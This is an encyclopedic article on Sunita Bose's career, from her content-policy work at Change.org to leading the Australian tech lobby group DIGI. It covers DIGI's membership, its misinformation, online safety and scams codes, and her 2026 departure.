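# Sunita Bose: career and leadership of the Digital Industry Group (DIGI)

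## Sunita Bose's career before DIGI

Sunita Bose is an Australian policy specialist who spent about seven years as managing director of the Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI), which represents Apple, Google, Meta, TikTok and other technology companies in Australian policy debates. In mid-2026, Curtis reported in *DIGI boss Sunita Bose exits role after seven years* that Bose would leave that August. The mid-2026 date is inferred, because the article gives no date but describes Australia's ban on under-16s using social media, which began in December 2025, as six months old.

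An industry association represents the shared interests of companies in the same line of business to government and the public, and those companies fund it jointly. Its staff write submissions on proposed laws, sit on advisory committees, talk to journalists and sometimes draft rules for the industry. DIGI is both a non-profit, as it calls itself, and a lobby group, as Curtis also calls it. Non-profit status means that no owner draws a profit from DIGI, but it does not make DIGI neutral.

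Before joining DIGI, Bose worked for aid agencies and then for a petition website, where her job was to decide what users could publish.

### Policy study and the aid agencies

Bose has a Master of Policy from the University of New South Wales. She concentrated on organisational policy, according to her biography on Western Sydney University's *Advisory Board* page. No biography gives the year of the degree.

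Bose spent seven years at Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, before joining Change.org. Personal Democracy Forum's *Sunita Bose*, a speaker biography from her time at Change.org, gives the most specific account of this work. Just before the move, she led the global communications strategy for Oxfam International's work on food security and climate change. Her other work was advocacy and fundraising to push companies and governments to do more about injustice and inequality in poorer countries. The author note under Bose's essay *Openness is hard, but here’s why it matters* (2017) names Oxfam Australia and UNICEF Australia, so she evidently worked for the Australian branches as well as internationally. International Institute of Communications' *Sunita Bose*, a later biography, also describes a mix of Australian and international roles.

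None of these pages gives dates for Bose's aid work. She started at DIGI in about 2019, after five years at Change.org, so the aid work would have run from roughly 2007 to 2014 if there were no gaps between jobs.

### Writing the rules at Change.org

Change.org, founded by Ben Rattray in 2007, is a website where anyone can start a petition and collect signatures. It is a company, though many users think it is a charity, and it is privately certified as a "B Corporation", a label for firms that meet certain social and environmental standards. In its early years it took advertising only from organisations that shared its progressive values. In 2012 leaked memos showed that it planned to accept advertisers of any political view. Rattray defended the change in HuffPost's *The Case for Change*, arguing that a company that wants to empower everybody cannot have a policy agenda. Bose probably arrived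 after that decision, and her job was to make it workable.

She set up the company's policy team in San Francisco and led the rewriting of its terms of service, privacy policy and community guidelines. According to Western Sydney University, the team had to plan for problems including bullying, hate speech, defamation, fake news, copyright, child protection and the exposure of personal information.

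Sources differ on her job title. ThinkProgress' *What's Changing At Change.org*, an investigation of the site's moderation, calls Bose "director of policy". It is undated but places the Charleston church shooting in the previous week, which makes it June 2015. Personal Democracy Forum gives the same title, also without a date. By July 2017 she was signing as "Global Head of Policy". The two later biographies give "Head of Global Policy", and RightsCon, a digital rights conference, lists her among its 2018 speakers as "Former Head of Policy and Global Brand". Someone has updated titles on that page since the conference, because it credits another speaker with a seat on Meta's Oversight Board, which did not exist in 2018. "Former" therefore may not mean that Bose had left by the conference. The sources establish only that she left some time between July 2017 and her start at DIGI.

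### What stayed up and what came down

Change.org did not check petitions before they appeared. Users could flag petitions they objected to, and staff in San Francisco and contractors elsewhere then checked them against the guidelines. Bose's team had an internal "decision flow" for the difficult categories, a series of steps for deciding whether content was bullying or hate speech. The company kept it secret so that people could not word petitions to evade it. Users posted more than 1,000 new petitions every day, and a small team reviewed the flags.

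In the fullest example of Bose applying these rules, she refused a request from Positive Women's Network, an American organisation, to edit or remove a petition. The petition, which a user posted on Change.org in June 2014, accused a named man of rape and of giving HIV to the user's sister. According to ThinkProgress, the network wrote that the text might not meet the company's own definition of a petition, which required a request to a decision-maker. The network also wrote that the words "already known for having AIDS" attacked a man for a medical condition, which the hate speech rule forbade.

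Bose said no, but the company would consider removal if the man himself complained. Until then, the decision was up to the person who had started the petition. "It's not our place to judge people's guilt or innocence," she wrote, and staff could not check every claim in more than 30,000 petitions a month. A petition written with the "sole intention" of revealing someone's HIV status would almost certainly break the rules.

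This answer has some merit. An outside group that wants a rape accusation deleted may be right, or may be silencing a victim's family, and Change.org had no way to find out which. But the answer doesn't address the disclosure of the man's HIV status. Whether he was guilty has no bearing on whether strangers should learn that he has HIV, and a test of "sole intention" allows the disclosure whenever someone attaches an accusation to it. Todd Heywood, a former Change.org contractor who writes about HIV and the criminal law, told ThinkProgress that outing people in this way exposes them to violence. The network's director, Naina Khanna, called the petition bullying and harassment.

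Other complaints were more about whether Change.org enforced its rules than about what the rules allowed. A petition asking a gaming forum to ban a user because "he's a homosexual" plainly broke the guidelines. ThinkProgress flagged it through the ordinary channel and waited nearly a week, but it disappeared only after a reporter contacted the company. SBS's *How Change.org is monetising your passions, and why you should care* (undated, but from about 2016, since it calls the company nine years old) describes a similar case in Australia. SBS raised with Change.org a petition claiming that gay parents were more likely to molest children. The company agreed that the petition fell far outside its rules, blamed a technical bug for the delay, and deleted it shortly after the article came out.

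Bose conceded the criticism about speed. "This is an area [in which] we're still catching up," she said in 2015, adding that the company was hiring someone to lead trust and safety. A former employee recalled that a team had previously read each day's new petitions to check for hate speech. Staff at Credo Mobilize, a progressive rival, still did so every morning. Reviewing petitions before anyone complained was therefore possible in principle, though it is unclear how well this would have worked with Change.org's volume.

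The same former employee also alleged that the biggest campaigns "were engineered internally", with staff finding a suitable person to front them. Bose saw no contradiction between this practice and being an open platform. She compared it to YouTube recommending videos, and said that a very small team supported a small proportion of petitions and that the company had ethical standards, including fact checking, for those it promoted. Change.org therefore checked facts in the campaigns it promoted but not in those it only hosted. That distinction is coherent, but it is harder to reconcile with Bose's description of the platform as "neutral" two years later.

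### The 2017 essay on openness

That essay, published on Change.org's own site on 12 July 2017, is the best first-hand evidence of what Bose thought in these years. Biographies also credit her with opinion pieces in TechCrunch, The Guardian, The Sydney Morning Herald and elsewhere, but give no titles or dates, and some may well date from her time at DIGI.

It opens with Josie Pohla, who at 14 started a petition about domestic violence and, by Bose's account, got the subject into the curriculum of every school in New South Wales. Pohla did not work for an organisation and had no access to politicians. For Bose, the purpose of an open platform is to give a direct outlet to people whom the powerful would otherwise never meet.

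An open platform also gives an outlet to people who post harmful content. Bose said users started about 30,000 new petitions a month, "some of which include harmful content". Under the approach she described, staff would remove hate speech, bullying and anything else the guidelines prohibited if a user flagged it and they agreed. Opinions that were merely offensive would stay, because openness meant "showing all sides of popular debates" and because deleting them would also prevent the conversations that might change them. She added that, in her experience, the most popular petitions were those that "fight for equality and tolerance".

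The argument relies heavily on the last claim, which comes with no figures. The largest petition in the site's history up to early 2017, with almost five million signatures, called on the Electoral College to reverse the result of the 2016 American election, which is not obviously about either equality or tolerance. More important, popularity is the wrong measure for the worst cases. ThinkProgress found a petition, since removed, that used a slur against a man and called for his removal "from existence". It had only 14 signatures, but one reader who knew him was enough for it to do harm.

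The distinction is reasonable, and most large platforms draw some version of it, but borderline petitions are hard to classify. A 2015 petition called for Caitlyn Jenner, who had come out as a transgender woman, to lose the Olympic gold medal she won in 1976. Its author congratulated Jenner on her courage, but activists read it as an attack on transgender people. Change.org left it up, and it passed 15,000 signatures. The progressive site MoveOn said it would have removed such a petition immediately, but MoveOn openly takes a political side, while Change.org, which Bose was defending, had stopped taking one.

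### Petitions, personal data and revenue

Giving it up was also good for business, because an open site could sell to any organisation. Change.org's main product was the sponsored petition. An organisation paid to have its petition shown to people who had just signed a similar one, and those who agreed to hear more became its contacts. Paste's *Change Dot Ugh*, which its contents suggest is from early 2017, repeats the Italian magazine L'Espresso's finding that each email address cost about two dollars in small orders and about 85 cents in large ones.

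The BigBrotherAwards (2016), run by German privacy campaigners, gave Change.org one of their negative prizes for this. The campaigners objected that the company profiled people's political opinions from the petitions they signed and made money from the profiles. European law gives political opinions special protection, and the campaigners argued that small print saying a signature implied acceptance of the privacy policy was not valid consent. They also found that the policy still relied on Safe Harbor, an arrangement for sending Europeans' data to the United States that the EU's highest court had struck down in October 2015.

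Campaigners reached these conclusions, not a court or regulator, although a former data protection commissioner of a German state had reached similar ones in an expert opinion. The award speech does not mention Bose, but the privacy policy was one of the three documents her team looked after, and a policy team should catch a reference to a defunct legal framework. The speech lists Oxfam and UNICEF, her former employers, among the organisations that used the site. According to BigBrotherAwards' *Time for Change* (2016), Change.org's representatives came to collect the prize, while the other winners stayed away.

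Bose responded to part of this in her essay, writing that Change.org never sold users' data to a third party without consent and that people chose through a check-box whether to hear from a sponsoring organisation. If the check-box worked as she described, that is a fair reply to the claim that the company simply sold its list, but it doesn't address the complaint about profiling, because a company can profile users for its own advertising without selling their data. Change.org told SBS that it profiled users only in the United States, but its privacy policy allowed it to collect the same information elsewhere.

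She also wrote about sponsored petitions in the past tense, saying that the business model had focused on them and that the company was now "shifting focus" to paid memberships. Change.org was in fact making this shift, but not voluntarily. It had laid off its 58-person business development department in August 2016 and about 100 more employees, 30 percent of the staff, the next month. In May 2017 the investor Reid Hoffman told Rao (2017) that the new board's main task would be to help the company make progress on a business model. But sponsored petitions had not ended when Bose wrote. A spokesperson had told Paste a few months earlier that selected organisations could keep buying them throughout 2017.

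In December 2018, at the very end of this period or just after it, the consumer group FACUA (2018) asked Spain's data protection agency to investigate a security flaw in the site. Anyone who entered a false name and a user's email address could see that user's identity, location, profession and photograph.

### What Bose said the work had taught her

In 2022 Bose discussed her earlier career in a *Leaders of tech Q&A* interview with auDA, which administers Australia's .au internet addresses. (The year is inferred from the interview's mention of a consultation closing that July.) She said Change.org had left her with "a firm belief in the democratising power" of an open internet and practical knowledge of what goes wrong on it. She had also had to implement foreign legislation, some of which she thought was written with only the biggest firms in mind. For smaller organisations, she said, that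 work can be "absolutely all consuming". She credited the experience with keeping her "solutions-oriented" when DIGI drafts industry codes or comments on bills.

She named no law or country, so nobody can check her example, but the general point is easy to believe. If the 100 people who left in September 2016 were 30 percent of the staff, about 230 remained, and by the following July they were running a site with 180 million users in 196 countries. A legislator who counted users would group Change.org with the largest platforms, even though it had far fewer employees to do the compliance work.

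The point is also convenient for DIGI. Change.org later joined the association as an associate member, but DIGI's best-known members are the companies that such laws are aimed at, and an argument for lighter rules for small firms can also lead to lighter rules for large ones.

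## Appointment to DIGI, its member companies and the 2026 departure

Bose started at DIGI in about 2019, counting back seven years from August 2026. News reports tend to round such figures, so the date could be off by a few months. It is also unclear whether anyone held the job before her. Curtis reported that Bose started as DIGI's only staff member, which makes the lack of a readily available announcement of her appointment less surprising.

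DIGI already existed in January 2019, when it joined five other industry bodies in asking a parliamentary committee to rein in a new law that let security agencies order communications companies to help them with surveillance. Communications Alliance's press release *Changes Recommended to Repair Government's Encryption Legislation* (2019) describes DIGI as including "representatives from Amazon, Facebook, Google, Oath, and Twitter". (Oath then owned Yahoo.) The wording suggests that DIGI was closer to a committee of company policy staff than an organisation with an office. The release quotes senior people from four of the six bodies but nobody from DIGI, perhaps because DIGI had no head at the time. This is weak evidence, since the release doesn't quote the mobile phone industry's association either.

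Bose had colleagues by mid-2022, when she spoke to auDA about the industry codes "our team develops". She was still signing DIGI's submissions to government herself, including DIGI (2022), on broadcasting law, and DIGI (2023), on cyber security. By May 2024 other people were signing them too. Jennifer Duxbury, "Director Policy, Regulatory Affairs and Research", signed DIGI (2024), on the classification of films, games and publications. Her title covers three subjects, which suggests that the staff was still small, but the headcount is unclear.

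### How DIGI works

DIGI charges its members a fee for each calendar year. It does not publish its fees, according to Information Age (2025), the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Google pays the same as Discord, or how much of its budget DIGI would lose if one of the largest companies left.

DIGI's website divides its work into advocacy, codes, research and partnerships. Advocacy mostly means writing submissions, often to tight deadlines. The site lists one on unfair trading practices dated 20 December 2024 and another on scams dated 24 December. Advocacy also includes sitting on government committees, and in 2022 DIGI worked with the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet through its seat on the Digital Experts Advisory Committee. For its codes work, DIGI writes and administers industry rules on online safety, scams and misinformation.

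DIGI's research can support its advocacy. It released a study by the consultancy Oxford Economics that put the "consumer surplus" of Australian households from free and cheap digital services at $7,836 in 2025. Consumer surplus is the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. It is a standard measure and a sensible one for free services, but it leaves out harm to people other than the user, which is what most of the laws DIGI comments on are about. DIGI's main partnership is DIGI Engage, a programme with the Australian government that trains young people to counter violent extremism.

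DIGI has had two classes of membership, founding and associate. According to its website, DIGI takes up an issue only if every founding member has a stake in it, and it does not lobby for any one company alone. Read literally, this rule gives each founding member something close to a veto, which associate members lack.

An association of rivals needs some rule like this. Apple and Spotify, for example, have fought for years over the commission Apple takes in its App Store, and DIGI could hardly represent both if it took a side. The rule also steers DIGI towards positions that burden none of its members. Every platform can agree with the proposal in DIGI's 2024 submission that the people who create and publish professional content, rather than the online services carrying it, should have to classify it.

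But DIGI cannot be applying the rule quite literally. In June 2026 it told the federal Office for the Arts that quotas for local content, or requirements to display it prominently, were "not feasible" on highly personalised services (DIGI, 2026). Spotify, TikTok and Google (which owns YouTube) have an obvious stake in this, but it is hard to see what stake eBay has, let alone HelloFresh, which delivers meal kits. In practice, DIGI probably requires only that no member objects.

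### Who the members are

DIGI's submissions usually begin with a list of its members. The lists below come from the 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026 submissions already mentioned.

| Date | Members DIGI named | Changes from the previous list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2022 | Founding: Apple, eBay, Google, Linktree, Meta, Snap, TikTok, Twitter, Yahoo. Associate: Change.org, Gofundme, ProductReview.com.au, Redbubble | – |
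| 19 April 2023 | Founding: Apple, eBay, Google, Linktree, Meta, Snap, Spotify, TikTok, Twitter, Yahoo | Spotify added; no associates named |
| 16 May 2024 | Founding: Apple, Discord, eBay, Google, Linktree, Meta, Microsoft, Snap, Spotify, TikTok, Twitch, X (formerly Twitter), Yahoo | Discord, Microsoft and Twitch added |
| 9 June 2026 | Apple, Discord, eBay, Google, HelloFresh, Meta, Microsoft, Pinterest, Snap, Spotify, TikTok, Twitch, Yahoo | HelloFresh and Pinterest added; Linktree and X gone |

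"Founding member" is clearly a grade of membership and is little guide to who founded DIGI. Of the nine founding members in 2022, only Google, Meta, Twitter and Yahoo correspond to names on the January 2019 list. Spotify, Discord, Microsoft and Twitch received the title later. Amazon was a member in 2019 but no longer one by 2022, though it is now indirectly represented through Twitch, which it owns. In its 2026 submission, DIGI dropped the label and wrote only that it represents "leading technology companies", so it is unclear whose shared interests the rule on its website now refers to.

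Curtis credits Bose with overseeing DIGI's expansion, and its staff and workload certainly grew. Counting associates, DIGI named thirteen members in both 2022 and 2026, but the 2026 list no longer includes the four associates or Linktree. These five were mostly small companies compared with Apple or Google, and they included all the Australian members (Linktree, Redbubble and ProductReview.com.au). DIGI still states on its website that it aims to bring together "global, Australian, large and scale-up technology companies", but none of the thirteen companies on the June 2026 list is Australian.

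It seems unlikely that DIGI still has associates but has stopped naming them, because Information Age found the same thirteen companies, and no others, on DIGI's website in late 2025. This also suggests that membership was stable for at least the half-year before Bose's departure.

HelloFresh is the odd one out on the list. One guess is that it joined because of consumer law. It sells by subscription, and DIGI's December 2024 submission on unfair trading practices responded to a Treasury consultation that covered subscriptions.

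The June 2026 member list includes Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all develop large AI models, but no specialist AI developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic. When DIGI comments on AI regulation, it therefore represents some of the companies that such rules would bind most directly, along with others, such as eBay and Pinterest, that are better known for using AI in their services.

The big platforms have no obvious alternative to DIGI. Australia's other technology lobby group, the Tech Council of Australia, does not represent the major social media companies or help write online safety codes, according to Information Age.

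DIGI's membership differs from the list of signatories to its misinformation code, which DIGI launched in February 2021 and any digital company can voluntarily adopt. According to Bose's account to auDA, the code had eight signatories in mid-2022: Adobe, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Redbubble, TikTok and Twitter. Adobe and Microsoft had signed but were not DIGI members, while the founding members eBay, Linktree, Snap and Yahoo had not signed. Microsoft later joined DIGI, but its being a signatory in 2022 does not show that DIGI was lobbying for it then.

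### X and Linktree

X remained a DIGI member for more than a year after DIGI expelled it from the code.

Twitter was one of DIGI's earliest known members. Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and renamed it X in July 2023, and late that year DIGI removed it from the list of members on its website. Soon afterwards DIGI removed X as a signatory of the misinformation code over a serious breach. On 1 February 2024, X reappeared on the website as a member. Information Age, which reconstructed most of this from archived copies of the site, gives no reason for X's removal from the member list or its return. X's membership may not have lapsed in between, because the website was not always up to date.

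DIGI told Information Age that it had suspended X in June 2025 for not paying that calendar year's invoice, but X's name and logo stayed on DIGI's website until at least mid-July. DIGI said X had given no warning that it would stop paying or that it wanted to leave.

X denied this. "We're a paid-up member of DIGI," a spokesperson told the magazine. DIGI later confirmed that X's payment had arrived, but would not say whether it would readmit the company. The two accounts are compatible if X paid late, and Information Age suggested that X may have forgotten the bill for months. Despite the payment, X was still missing from the list in June 2026, a year after the suspension.

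In May 2025, a month before its suspension, X took the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, to court over a new standard for harmful online content. DIGI had earlier told the Commissioner that its members had "considerable concern" about the new rules, and had complained of a lack of consultation. Nothing suggests that the lawsuit led to the suspension, and the only reason DIGI gave was the unpaid invoice.

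Linktree, which makes web pages that gather a person's links in one place, left more quietly. It was on DIGI's member list in May 2024 but was gone from the website by 16 August, having become only a supporter of DIGI's work on industry codes. Linktree did not answer Information Age's questions. DIGI said only that membership was up to each company and that companies often change their involvement as their "priorities and budgets" change. Budget is a plausible reason for a firm of Linktree's size. As a supporter, it could stay involved with the codes, which might apply to it, without being a full member of a lobby group for much bigger companies.

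### The departure in 2026

DIGI announced Bose's departure in a press release, which Curtis reported in an article online by 13 July 2026. In the release, Bose said she was "particularly proud" of DIGI's role in online safety, scams, misinformation and media literacy, and in bringing industry and government together. She said it was difficult to leave an organisation she had put so much of herself into building, but that this was "the right time for me to pursue a new leadership challenge", which she did not specify. Departing executives usually make such statements, and hers neither supports nor rules out any other reason for leaving.

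Curtis noted the timing. The social media ban for under-16s was already in force, and the government was preparing two more measures. Anika Wells, the communications minister, had said that a "digital duty of care" would go to Parliament before the end of the year. It would require companies to make online safety central to product design. The government was also finishing its news bargaining incentive, which is meant to make large technology companies pay media organisations. Curtis expected both to lead to disputes with DIGI's members.

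Parliament has since passed both. The news law came first, in August, the month Bose was due to leave. It passed a day after new restrictions on gambling advertisements, according to SBS News' *Australia's new media bargaining laws put pressure on tech platforms to pay* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* that the law imposes a levy of 2.5 percent on the local advertising revenue of four platforms unless they strike deals with eight news businesses. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, so all four platforms belong to DIGI members. The levy is a hard case for DIGI's rule about shared interests because it applies to only four of the thirteen member companies.

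The duty of care affects more of them. Parliament passed it on 25 November 2026, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* explains that it sets minimum safety standards, adds specific duties to protect under-18s, and covers gaming services, app providers and AI chatbots as well as social media. If Bose left on schedule, she left about three months before it passed, and someone else would have led DIGI's response during that time.

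It is unclear who that was, or what Bose did next. Biographies from before the announcement call her DIGI's managing director, but they are not evidence that she stayed on. One of them, on Western Sydney University's advisory board page, gave that title in February 2026, when it was still correct.

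## The industry codes DIGI wrote under Bose

While Bose was managing director, DIGI drafted codes on misinformation, illegal and age-inappropriate material, and scams. It wrote some of them alone and some with other industry associations.

An Australian industry code usually begins when the government or a regulator asks for one. Industry associations write a draft, publish it for comment and revise it. A code with no law behind it, such as the misinformation code, is voluntary and binds only the companies that sign it. Online safety codes are backed by the Online Safety Act 2021. If the eSafety Commissioner is satisfied that a draft contains appropriate community safeguards, the Commissioner registers it and it becomes enforceable, with fines of up to $49.5 million (Medianet, 2025). It then applies to every company that offers the kind of service it covers, whether or not the company belongs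 to DIGI.

The Commissioner can also refuse a draft and write an industry standard instead, which is just as binding. In 2023 the Commissioner registered most of the first drafts but refused two, one for messaging and similar services and one for websites, apps and file storage, mainly because they did not commit those services to detecting known child abuse material. The standards the Commissioner wrote in their place took effect in December 2024. Industry associations that ask too little of their members can therefore lose control of the wording, which gives them a strong reason to write codes the Commissioner can accept.

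### How the misinformation code works

In December 2019 the government asked the major platforms for a voluntary code on disinformation and news quality, according to the first report on the code by the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA). The government told ACMA, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to oversee the code's development and report on whether the platforms' measures were adequate, but gave it no power to rewrite the code or punish a company that broke it.

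DIGI launched the *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation* on 22 February 2021. It covers disinformation, which is false content that people spread deliberately, and misinformation, which is false content that they spread innocently. ACMA wanted the code to cover both, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The code's preamble describes DIGI as an association that "advocates for the interests of the digital industry" (DIGI, 2021).

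Jennifer Duxbury, DIGI's policy director, led the work on this code, and Bose spoke for it in public. Bose told auDA in 2022 that the pandemic, which reached Australia a few months after the government's request, had "stress-tested" the code in a way that ordinary times might not have.

Every signatory must have safeguards against harmful misinformation and disinformation and must report on them each year. Other commitments are optional, including those on advertising revenue, political advertising and support for research, and each company publishes a list of the ones it has chosen. Letting companies choose makes some sense for a code that covers both TikTok and Adobe, which mainly sells design software, but it also means two signatories may have promised quite different things.

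The commitments cover systems rather than particular posts. A member of the public can complain to DIGI that a signatory has materially breached its commitments, but DIGI tells people on its *Transparency reporting* page to take complaints about individual items to the platform.

DIGI reviewed the code in 2022. The original version applied only where false content posed a "serious and imminent" threat of harm, and the revision changed this to "serious and credible", Gizmodo Australia reported. The change matters because a false claim about childhood vaccines, for example, may do its damage over years, and a platform could have argued that such a threat was never imminent.

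The review also reduced reporting requirements for services with fewer than one million monthly users in Australia, in line with Bose's concern for smaller firms, but few smaller firms signed the code. It had eight signatories in mid-2022 and nine in 2024, according to InnovationAus' *Watchdog lashes platforms’ ‘patchy’ misinformation data again*. By then Twitter was no longer a signatory, and Legitimate and Twitch, which Amazon owns, had joined.

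The number of signatories has since fallen. ACMA's *Summary 4th report to government* lists eight, with Legitimate no longer among them, and its next report lists seven. Adobe is probably the latest to leave, since it is missing from a list of participants published in June 2026.

### What the annual reports measure

Signatories published their first reports on 22 May 2021, three months after the launch, and have reported on each calendar year since. From the second set onwards, an outside expert, Hal Crawford, reviewed the reports and wrote guidelines for improving them. In June 2025 DIGI replaced Crawford with Shaun Davies, a researcher at UTS who had worked at Microsoft, one of the signatories. DIGI describes the reviewer as independent, although it makes the appointment itself.

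DIGI's *Tech companies release latest data on misinformation fight under Australian code* (2025) gives figures from the reports for 2024. YouTube removed 5,169 videos uploaded from Australian internet addresses. TikTok removed more than 20,000 harmful misinformation videos, and its "proactive" removal rate in Australia was consistently above 95 percent. Meta and the fact-checking service of the news agency AAP ran a media literacy campaign that reached 2.5 million Australians.

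These figures are weak evidence of how well the code works. YouTube's total includes spam and scams as well as misinformation, so readers can't tell how many of the videos were misinformation. A proactive removal rate is normally the share of removed videos that a platform found before anyone reported them. It excludes videos that were never removed, so TikTok could score 95 percent while missing most of the misinformation on its service.

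Bose was more positive, saying in the release, "These reports show just how seriously platforms are taking their responsibilities." She added that signatories were "investing heavily" in protecting people. The reports contain evidence of investment, much of it in AI. Google extended SynthID, which puts a hidden marker in AI-generated material, to text and video. Meta, TikTok and Adobe improved their tools for labelling such material or recording where it came from. These measures show effort, but they do not establish that the problem was reduced.

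In its annual report for the following year, DIGI gave a larger figure, with platforms blocking millions of fake accounts in Australia in 2025, according to MLex's *Big Tech platforms block 'millions of fake accounts' in Australia* (2026). Platforms block fake accounts for many reasons, including ordinary fraud, so this figure too is only loosely connected to misinformation. DIGI also reported that no major foreign disinformation campaign had yet targeted Australia, which is reassuring only if the platforms would have noticed one. In the same report, DIGI warned that AI was making such campaigns harder to track.

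### The removal of X

The code's hardest test came in 2023, before Australia's referendum on the Voice to Parliament, a proposed Indigenous advisory body. X had a policy against some kinds of misleading information during a referendum campaign. On 26 September the advocacy group Reset Tech Australia noticed that X had apparently removed the tool for reporting such information. The group tried to contact X the next day, according to its *Statement on removal of X's signatory status*, and then complained to DIGI.

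The complaint relied on provision 5.11 of the code, which covers users' ability to report content that breaks a platform's policies. A complaints subcommittee decided the case. Its members were independent of both DIGI and the signatories, as UTS's *Truth and consequences* (2023) explains, so Bose did not control the decision.

X agreed to send representatives to a meeting in November but withdrew with less than two hours' notice, citing ill health, according to Information Age's *X kicked off misinformation code for serious breach*. It made no written submission and did not answer the subcommittee's questions. The subcommittee called this "disappointing and irresponsible", upheld the complaint and removed X as a signatory. DIGI published the decision on 27 November, more than six weeks after the vote.

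As Brookes pointed out in *Musk shtick*, removal was the strongest sanction available. It also released X from its duty to report, which left the public with less information about the company that had broken the code. Removal might have threatened a company that cared about its reputation with Australian officials. But at the time X also had not paid, and may have been refusing to pay, a fine for breaching other online safety rules, so it is not surprising that a voluntary scheme did not constrain it. X remained a member of DIGI after its removal from the code, until its membership lapsed much later over an unpaid invoice.

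Still, the process worked as written. An outside group complained, and an independent committee ruled against a company that was paying DIGI membership fees. An association that simply protected its members would have avoided setting up such a committee or found a way to reject the complaint.

### The case against self-regulation

Although one ruling went in Reset Tech Australia's favour, its *Functioning or failing* describes "a complete failure of the current approach" and recommends that a regulator draft and supervise a replacement for the code. It also proposes letting ACMA impose a standard when a code has substantial deficiencies, without waiting for total failure.

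ACMA's complaints were narrower but perhaps more damaging, because it had to read the reports every year. ACMA (2024) found the reports inconsistent and the data patchy, and concluded that "Australians cannot be confident that platforms are delivering on code commitments". No signatory had supplied Australian figures for all the outcomes it had promised. ACMA also saw "no discernible progress" on agreeing performance indicators, which are needed to tell whether a platform has improved since the previous year.

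A year later, ACMA (2025) credited most signatories with modest improvements. According to Telecompaper's *ACMA calls for more consistent reporting under Australian disinformation code*, most of the seven signatories were providing a substantial proportion of Australian data by ACMA's fifth report, but ACMA still found gaps in standard measures and in comparability between platforms.

DIGI replied, in substance, that the code was improving. It cited the changes made in 2022 and promised that the next review would consider ACMA's recommendations on reporting, governance and complaints. The slow improvement in the data gives this reply some support, but the reply does not address the objection about enforcement, because better reports would not have made X cooperate.

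The government tried to pass a misinformation bill that would have let ACMA require platforms to keep records and, if self-regulation failed, approve an enforceable code or set standards. The bill's transparency duties were meant to align broadly with the aims of DIGI's code, according to the Australian Parliament's *Transparency, integrity and compliance measures for digital platform providers*, so companies already meeting their promises would have had less to fear from it. But critics saw a threat to free speech, and in November 2024 the government dropped the bill because it had "no pathway" through the Senate, SBS reported. DIGI's code was then the only instrument in Australia dealing specifically with misinformation, according to UTS (2025) in its description of its submission to DIGI's next review.

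That review opened on 30 September 2025, when DIGI (2025) invited comments until 3 November. The main question in the discussion paper was whether the code should drop misinformation and cover only disinformation. There is a reasonable argument for this, because people who share a false claim in good faith are not attacking anybody, and deciding which of their claims are false is what made the bill so unpopular. But platforms often cannot tell whether someone believes what they post, and a false health claim is just as dangerous when the person sharing it is sincere. One response, *Submission to the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation*, argued strongly against the narrower scope. The timing also looked bad for DIGI, which raised the idea less than a year after the threat of legislation had gone away.

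The review led to an updated code in 2026. According to MLex, it requires platforms to explain their algorithms better, label AI-generated content and formally support election integrity. It is unclear whether the updated code still covers misinformation. ACMA's fifth report still used the code's full name, which suggests that it does, but the report covered a year when the old version applied.

### The online safety codes and AI

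DIGI developed the online safety codes with other associations. The first group of codes, which the Commissioner registered in 2023, covers the most serious illegal material, such as child sexual abuse and support for terrorism. The second group, completed in September 2025, is meant to keep under-18s away from pornography, extreme violence, and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. DIGI developed the second group with four other associations, which represent mobile phone companies, telecommunications companies, electronics suppliers and the games industry.

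When eSafety announced the last of the new codes, it explained that the maximum penalty applies to each breach of a direction to comply with a code. The Commissioner therefore normally has to order a company to comply before seeking the fine. This process is slower than an immediate penalty, but a company cannot escape it by missing a meeting or leaving the scheme, as X could with the misinformation code.

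These rules came to cover generative AI while industry was still drafting them. In 2023 the Commissioner held back the search engine code because Google and Microsoft were adding AI to search. The revised code requires search companies to reduce the risk that those features will return or produce material such as synthetic child abuse images. The Commissioner's standard for websites and apps covers AI services with a high risk of generating such material, as well as sites that distribute AI models. The second group of codes also covers companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Broadly, if a chatbot can produce sexual content or encourage self-harm, its provider must take steps to keep that material from children, including checking ages where the risk is high.

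The Commissioner also supervises chatbots by means other than the codes. In March 2026 eSafety published a report on how four AI companion services protect Australian children, according to its *Log 207 Document Set* (2026). eSafety got the information under the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, a separate scheme that lets it demand answers from companies.

Many participants in a Senate inquiry into children's online safety doubted the industry codes, according to the Australian Parliament's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*. The government shared some of these doubts, so it planned to replace the codes. In November 2026, Parliament passed a digital duty of care that supersedes them and raises the maximum fine to $109 million or 5 percent of global revenue, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026).

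The online safety codes will probably last until late 2027. The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) would repeal the codes and standards a year after the bill becomes law, though the final Act may differ. The draft repeals only codes made under the online safety legislation, so the misinformation code, which has never been backed by legislation, could outlast codes that the Commissioner can enforce.

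### The scams code

DIGI launched the Australian Online Scams Code in July 2024. Like the misinformation code, it is voluntary. Signatories commit to measures such as blocking scams, giving users a way to report them and sharing information with the authorities. DIGI also publishes a guide to reporting scams to platforms. The code had even less time to show results than DIGI's other codes, because Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. The framework lets the government impose binding duties on digital platforms, banks and telecommunications companies, with fines of up to about $50 million.

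## What Bose and DIGI have said about regulation and AI

While DIGI was writing codes, Bose was also trying to influence government legislation, partly by serving on committees. She sat on the federal government's Digital Experts Advisory Committee, according to the International Institute of Communications. In 2022 she told auDA that such committees were "vitally important" because they could help with every policy that affects the technology sector.

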